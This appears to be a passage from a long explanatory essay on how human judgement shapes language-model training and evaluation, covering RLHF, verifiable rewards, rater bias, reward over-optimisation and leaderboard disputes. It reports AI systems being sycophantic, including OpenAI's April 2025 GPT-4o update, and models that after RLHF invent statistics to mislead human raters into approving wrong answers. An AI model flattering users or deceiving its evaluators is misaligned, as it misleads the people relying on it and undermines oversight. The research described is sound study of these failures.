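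A weighted sum might help a decision tree even if no clinician had influenced the weights. The tree splits patients on one measurement at a time, and with only about 1,150 patients to learn from, it may fail to find a useful sum by itself. One could test this by adding a sum whose weights came from the patients' outcomes instead of the clinicians' estimates, and comparing the gains.

Dean and colleagues also write that a centaur does best when people contribute information the algorithm lacks, such as tacit knowledge. People could not do that in this study, because the formula could only rework the recorded measurements. The gain might therefore be larger where clinicians can add what they learned from talking to the patient.

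Orfanoudaki and colleagues projected that the centaur could reduce readmissions by 26.4%. They got this figure by simulating what the hospital might do with better predictions, not by using the centaur to treat patients and counting how many returned.

The study's main limitation as evidence about chatbots is that it used human judgement differently from RLHF. The algorithm took the clinicians' estimate as an input and learned to predict whether the patient came back. If clinicians were wrong about older patients, for example, the algorithm could learn from the outcomes to give their estimate less weight for those patients. In RLHF, human judgement is the target, so the chatbot learns to give answers that raters would prefer. If they prefer a wrong answer, nothing in the reward corrects the error. The Mayo result therefore gives little reason to expect RLHF to make a model more accurate.

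### Whether human feedback explains the success of language models

If success means answers that people like, Saghafian and Idan have a strong case. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model more than a hundred times its size. This evidence is partly circular, since a model trained to satisfy raters should do well when raters judge it. Still, training a chatbot to answer the question was a real achievement, because one that doesn't is of little use, however much information it contains.

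They also claim that human feedback improved how models think. Their evidence is a study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*. The researchers gave OpenAI's models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among the older models, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when the researchers stopped them from working through the problem in writing.

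According to Saghafian and Idan, Hagendorff and colleagues thought heavier use of RLHF was the most plausible reason. This is a conjecture, because the newer models differed from the older ones in more than their use of human feedback, and the study did not compare one model before and after RLHF.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes that comparison on the multiple-choice parts of a range of academic and professional exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%, so GPT-4 had learned nearly all it knew about subjects like law and biology before raters judged its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved it a good deal. Feedback seems to have helped the model choose a true statement over a popular false one.

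Even producing answers that people prefer may take less human feedback than InstructGPT used. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, using no comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little further training to learn what a good answer looks like.

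LIMA still depended on the judgement of the people who wrote the answers and the researchers who carefully picked or wrote each example. Saghafian and Idan could fairly count it as a centaur, because their framework includes training on demonstrations. But the experiment undermines the idea that a good chatbot needs a large body of raters' preferences. It also measured success by people's preferences, which still favoured GPT-4.

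### Training without raters

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a software test, rather than from a rater.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts, and the training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

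advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

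Guo and colleagues trained the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without demonstrations or a reward model. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. During training, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models needed raters' intuition to reason well.

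R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read, however, and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and, later, a training stage that combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. That stage raised the AIME score by less than two points and the score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would like an answer, by about 25 points.

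This comes close to separating the two kinds of training. Training on automatic checks produced most of the gain in mathematics, and training on preferences produced much of the gain in how pleasing the answers were. But the preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model came from another DeepSeek model rather than human raters, and AlpacaEval also uses an AI judge. The result shows what training on preferences adds, regardless of whether the preferences come from people.

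R1-Zero still depended partly on human judgement. People had written much of the text it learned from in pretraining, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages included answers from OpenAI's models, which raters had helped to shape. Someone also had to choose the problems and check the reference answers, because an incorrect reference answer would cause training to reward the wrong solution every time.

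Later work on programming relies on the same kind of check. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes two models that first learned from synthetic examples of reasoning. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on running its programs, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC learned only from the examples. Both also refined their programs repeatedly when solving a problem. None of these steps requires a rater's preference, though people still had to curate the problems.

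OpenAI has measured another human contribution to its coding models' performance, one that later training made unnecessary. In 2024, the company entered a version of its o1 model in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem but could submit only 50, so the researchers designed a procedure for choosing them, partly by running the candidates on tests. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the model scored 213 points with this procedure, 57 more than it would have scored by submitting candidates at random.

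For the next model, o3, the researchers left out such hand-made procedures and relied on further reinforcement learning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 was rated 2724 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 2214 for the o1 system. It checked its own solutions without being given a procedure for doing so. The model learned much of its process in training, whereas Kasparov's "better process" had come from the players.

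### How OpenAI trained o1

Saghafian and Idan treat OpenAI's o1 as a partial exception to their argument. Before answering, o1 writes out its reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought. Saghafian and Idan say that OpenAI trained it to follow chains of thought that people had produced, and that this brought human input into its learning. They still don't consider it a full centaur, because written reasoning is conscious and therefore isn't intuition.

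OpenAI's descriptions do not support the first part. OpenAI says that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed, and does not mention chains written by people. It also says it could not train users' preferences into the chain of thought, because it wanted the model to express its thoughts unaltered so that people could monitor them.

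Giambattista Parascandolo, one of the researchers, was more explicit in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* talk (2024). He said good examples of thinking were hard to find because people "don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere", so the researchers had the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), his colleague Łukasz Kaiser explained how the company trains reasoning models in general. The developer has either a known correct answer or a program that can check answers, and the training reinforces the reasoning that led to a correct result.

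These accounts don't rule out the use of some human examples. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes that exactly how o1 works is not public, and OpenAI may have used people's written solutions at some stage. But if OpenAI's description is broadly right, much of o1's improvement came from reasoning the model generated itself, which makes it further from being a centaur than Saghafian and Idan supposed. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

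Their claim about what such training leaves out is better supported. When OpenAI asked people to compare an early version of o1 with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. A program can test code but can't easily test whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, so developers still need human judgement for that kind of task.

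### When pleasing people and being right conflict

Saghafian and Idan accept that centaurs are not always superior. They propose measuring both how well a model does its task and how closely it matches people's preferences or behaviour. These two measures are nearly the same if a chatbot's task is to be helpful and its users decide what is helpful. The same is true of a model built to simulate the people in a psychology experiment, because it should make the errors that people make.

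For other tasks the scores can diverge. Saghafian and Idan cite studies in which models reproduced people's cognitive biases and did worse as a result. A model trained on approval may also flatter its users, a tendency called sycophancy. Saghafian and Idan expect that better methods will combine the two aims by learning when to follow intuition. This requires some evidence of when intuition is wrong. The Mayo researchers had that evidence because they knew which patients had come back, but a developer who has only raters' comparisons does not.

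Mathematics is the extreme case, because a proof can be correct even if everyone who reads it dislikes it. If a model writes a proof in the language of Lean, a proof-checking program, Lean can check every step. People have to make sure that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, but after that, the proof's correctness does not depend on raters, even if they helped train the model that found it.

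### The absent person

A more basic objection to calling a trained model a centaur is that no person is there when it answers. Saghafian and Idan could reply that a merger means the human part is now inside the model. The Mayo researchers present the person's absence as an advantage. Orfanoudaki and colleagues designed their method so that people contribute while the algorithm is being built, and a hospital can then use it without constant human supervision.

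If human judgement stored in a model's parameters is enough to make it a centaur, it is difficult to say which models are not centaurs. A pretrained language model would arguably qualify before any rater has seen it, because it has already learned from billions of sentences in which people state preferences, give opinions and explain decisions. Saghafian and Idan avoid this problem by counting such text as ordinary data and requiring a separate source of human judgement with a limit on its influence. That is a reasonable way to classify training methods, but it has little to do with whether a person and a machine are working together.

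The comparison with companies also fails here. After a merger, the staff of both firms can still handle an unforeseen order, but the raters and the clinicians whose estimates went into the Mayo formula are no longer involved. Some of the transplant clinicians in that study said that ensuring support at home could prevent a return to hospital, especially for older patients. A clinician at the bedside can ask who will be there when the patient gets home, but the formula has no input for the answer.

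## How raters' errors pass into the model

A model trained on raters' choices learns their mistakes along with their good judgement. Random mistakes, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button, largely cancel out when enough raters compare the same answers. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. But when most raters make the same mistake, the majority vote repeats it, and the reward model learns it as a preference.

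### Disagreement between raters

Any two of InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to produce comparisons automatically, puts the usual range at 60% to 75%. Three doctoral students who judged answers to 300 prompts for that project agreed nearly 80% of the time. AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they may have shared the same mistakes.

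Agreement between raters also depends on what they have to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in models' answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer, but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Raters can easily see a refusal but may need to do some research to find a factual error.

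A standard reward model treats disagreement as noise around a single correct ranking. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in existing datasets into ten categories and found that most had other causes, such as a vague request or different tastes in style. If someone asks only whether her rice is safe, one rater may think she wants a yes or no and another that she wants an explanation. Hiring more raters would give a more accurate measure of this split but wouldn't remove it. Training with a weak penalty can still make the model almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority preferred.

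Developers can at least record disagreements between raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five raters judged each comparison independently and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and software engineering experience to judge code. Their explanations can help a developer see whether a rater made a mistake or had different preferences.

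### Whose preferences the data contain

Even a large group of raters may leave out many of the people who will use the model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) records who its raters are. It covers 1,500 people across 75 countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. Each person filled in a survey about their background, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, then talked to several models and rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating links to the person's profile, so researchers can compare groups. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to study personalised fine-tuning, which adapts a model to one user's preferences.

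Raters can only choose among the answers they see, however. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had picked to express different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone struggling with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and the answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

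Raters can choose only among the candidate answers they are shown, which limits what they can teach a model. Developers usually draw these answers at random. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer expressing traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one, and adding more raters would not have solved the problem.

To remedy this, the researchers prompted one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Models trained on choices from these sets learned people's differing values better than models trained on ordinary sets drawn from all 21 models. The researchers then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

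### Confidence, length and style

Hosking and colleagues also tested what a rater's overall score measures. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten types of error, and a different group scored its quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. In the unsure answers, they reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

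Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that training passes this bias on to the model. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Adding more crowdworkers would not fix this error, because a confident tone sways most of them in the same direction. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters who have an incentive to be accurate, but did not test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions could also bias raters in the same direction. For example, if long shifts made them all careless in the same way, they would still agree, and a check for disagreement would not detect the problem.

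The best-known stylistic bias is towards longer answers. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, controlling for length reduced the apparent gain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the answers raters choose tend to be longer, and that RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight tendency of this kind.

Part of the amplification comes from the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with reward models' scores. The scores conflicted with the majority's choice in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), whereas the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers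 that had them (+0.36).

These reward models were trained on data in which the biases were mild. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model learns to use any feature that predicts the rater's choice, and a list is easier to detect than a sound argument. If good answers often contain lists, the model can predict many choices correctly without learning the reasons behind them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would preserve the correlation.

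Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore added training pairs in which the answer with the unnecessary feature always lost. The share of the reward models' judgements that conflicted with the human majority's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people favoured the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The reward models did about as well as before on a standard test.

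Length corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made reward models worse at predicting raters' choices overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. An answer may be longer because it includes something useful, such as a warning about how long rice stood on the stove. Correcting one bias may also lead training to exploit another that the reward model still has.

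### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The problem has persisted in later models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven model families, in which models agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average after a simple statement of opinion.

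Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model used the results to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

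The researchers then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief and could not look anything up, so the agreeing answer probably persuaded some of them.

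In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two other reasons why raters may favour agreement. A rater might choose the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or might hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues expect the second problem to be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Having someone else rate them might help, but they have not tested this.

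### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who rate their own conversations are in this position. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an update that made the company's model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real problem, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. The company did not publish figures showing how much each change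 contributed.

The tests before release also misled OpenAI. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

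The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If users like being flattered, they will rate a flattering model higher in both training and testing. Trying the update on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the extra ratings would have had the same bias.

Within days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the earlier version of the model. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

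### How much raters favour agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether raters favour agreement even when the user is wrong. They used an AI grader on three public datasets to judge users' claims and how far each answer agreed with them. The grader matched people's labels on about 92% of test items.

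| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public voting site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally. Part of the gap was legitimate, because in Anthropic's data it was 14.5 points for factual claims that were correct. The most worrying result came from Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment.

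The difference suggests that better data collection can reduce the pressure towards agreement. It does not show which change would help, because the datasets differ in their raters, prompts and answers. Even if raters favour agreement only with correct claims, a reward model trained on their judgements might learn that agreement is good in general.

Whether training then increases sycophancy depends on the strength of the preferences as well as their number. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and define the bias as

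bias = average of log [ P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) ]

If the bias is positive and the reward model fits raters' preferences exactly, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward, and light training makes the model agree more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the answer correcting the user is excellent. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about 0.41 in the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the bias is their weighted average, 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Training would reduce sycophancy here, even though a majority of raters favoured agreement in most pairs.

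To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

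To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Picking answers this way produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary reward model. For the hardest misconceptions, choosing the best of 4,096 answers with the ordinary reward model gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

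Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. But the method needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

Replacing raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points more common than with rubrics that played those values down. Inappropriate agreement can also increase after training, depending on what the prompt includes. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised it by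 about 7 points.

### Over-optimisation

Even if raters never made a mistake, the reward model would sometimes give a poor answer a high score, and training makes such answers more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90% of the comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. Those scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

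The researchers optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the model by averaging log [ p(y) / start(y) ], the quantity that RLHF penalises, over the answers it now gave. With d as the square root of this average, the gain in true quality was

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

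Here α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For the best of n answers, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

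Two processes contribute to this pattern. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the top score tends to overstate quality. If the errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, only about half of any gain in score is real. Such errors would slow the improvement but not reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the answers have become too long.

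Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

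Fresh comparisons should help more, because raters would then judge the kinds of output the model had started to produce, as they did in the early experiments with simulated robots. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting comparisons in k rounds and training a new reward model each time would raise final quality by β × d × log k.

A 2026 study shows how slowly the benefit of more comparisons grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of the problem,

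gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the model's distance from the starting model (d² in Gao and colleagues' notation), σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The problem resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M.

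Aouad and colleagues tested this on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This square root increases by only 40% over this range, while M increases 500-fold. The pattern held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the choices.

More raters can thus overcome much random error, though with sharply diminishing returns. Neither experiment could show what happens when raters share a bias, because the stand-in's preferences were defined as correct. If raters did share a bias, collecting more comparisons would make the model reproduce it more accurately.

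Developers have also tried combining several reward models, so that an answer needs to score well with more than one. Aouad and colleagues cite research on this as a way to reduce over-optimisation, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says it does "not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if reward models trained on similar comparisons make some of the same mistakes.

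### Answers that raters cannot check

When a question is hard, training a model can make its raters less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They compared the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task.

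The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students' checking, since the students usually wrote only a few simple tests.

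| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After RLHF, the readers in the first row did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

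Both versions of the reading model sometimes invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly and contradicted itself less often. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which some incorrect programs passed.

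If each reader judged independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing, taking a majority vote among several readers would make this worse after RLHF. Before RLHF, a single reader in the first row approved 41% of wrong answers, and a majority of five would approve only 33%. After RLHF, a single reader approved 65%, and a majority of five would approve 77%.

Allowing raters more time may not be enough either. The raters whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, but the model trained with it still misled readers. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce, but here it did little better than guessing.

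The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, so its error rates may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026. But it gives fairly good evidence that the problem came from rewarding raters' approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. For work that no automatic check can grade, researchers have tried having another AI help the raters.

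## People's judgement as the measure of a finished model

After training, someone has to judge whether the model is good, and open-ended work usually has no answer key. The public can vote for the answers they prefer from different models, or experts can grade answers against a professional standard. A newer proposal is to have a person work with the model and score what they produce together.

### How votes become a rating

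LMArena is a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site computes its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns raters' choices into rewards, but here each model gets a single number for all its answers. Ranking models by the share of votes they win would overrate those that mostly faced weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

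On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB) / 400))

In March 2025, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, a model from the AI company Cohere, scored 1097 and 1059 on a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. The higher-rated version's 38-point lead means it should win about 55 of every 100 votes between them. Nine other models ranked between the two, so a difference of ten places on the leaderboard could reflect an advantage that most visitors would never notice.

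The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. This prediction fails if C is good at exactly the things A does badly. It also requires a chain of comparisons linking all the models, and the site keeps retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

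### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, examined data from 2 million votes. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

A measured rating is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and on which prompts. The version with the highest rating was probably lucky, so its rating tends to be too high. Cohere's ratings had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With errors that large, the highest-rated of 27 identical versions would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

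The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

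Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that this 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise. If the errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 points. For the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B it would be about 34, so their 38-point gap is probably real, but it only slightly exceeds the margin. But developers who submit many versions and publish the best are exploiting this noise.

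New votes remove the luck from a published score but leave real differences between versions in place. LMArena thinks it is good if the site helps developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that choosing among dozens of hidden scores gives developers a strong incentive to game the leaderboard.

The operators say that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. They promised to mark retired models. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked them to go further by banning the withdrawal of scores and publishing a limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

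The two sides also give different figures for the share of voting data that goes to open models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly because they count different models. Singh and colleagues report 8.8% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other downloadable models, or about 38.5% together. LMArena, which objected to the 8.8% figure, puts the share at 40.9%, close to that total.

### Llama 4 and the correction for style

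According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, Meta tuned one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model specifically for the leaderboard. When someone asked it the time, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the leaderboard version was the one available to the public. If visitors like this style, more votes will confirm the high rating rather than correct it, just as more user ratings would have supported OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

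One remedy is to include style in the formula. LMArena introduced a correction of this kind in 2024:

log-odds that A wins = rating gap + a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in formatting)

The gap is measured on the formula's logarithmic scale, and a and b are estimated from the votes, together with the ratings. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, a is positive, and a wordy model gets less credit for its wins. Like the length corrections for reward models, this correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. It also doesn't correct for false statements in short, plain answers.

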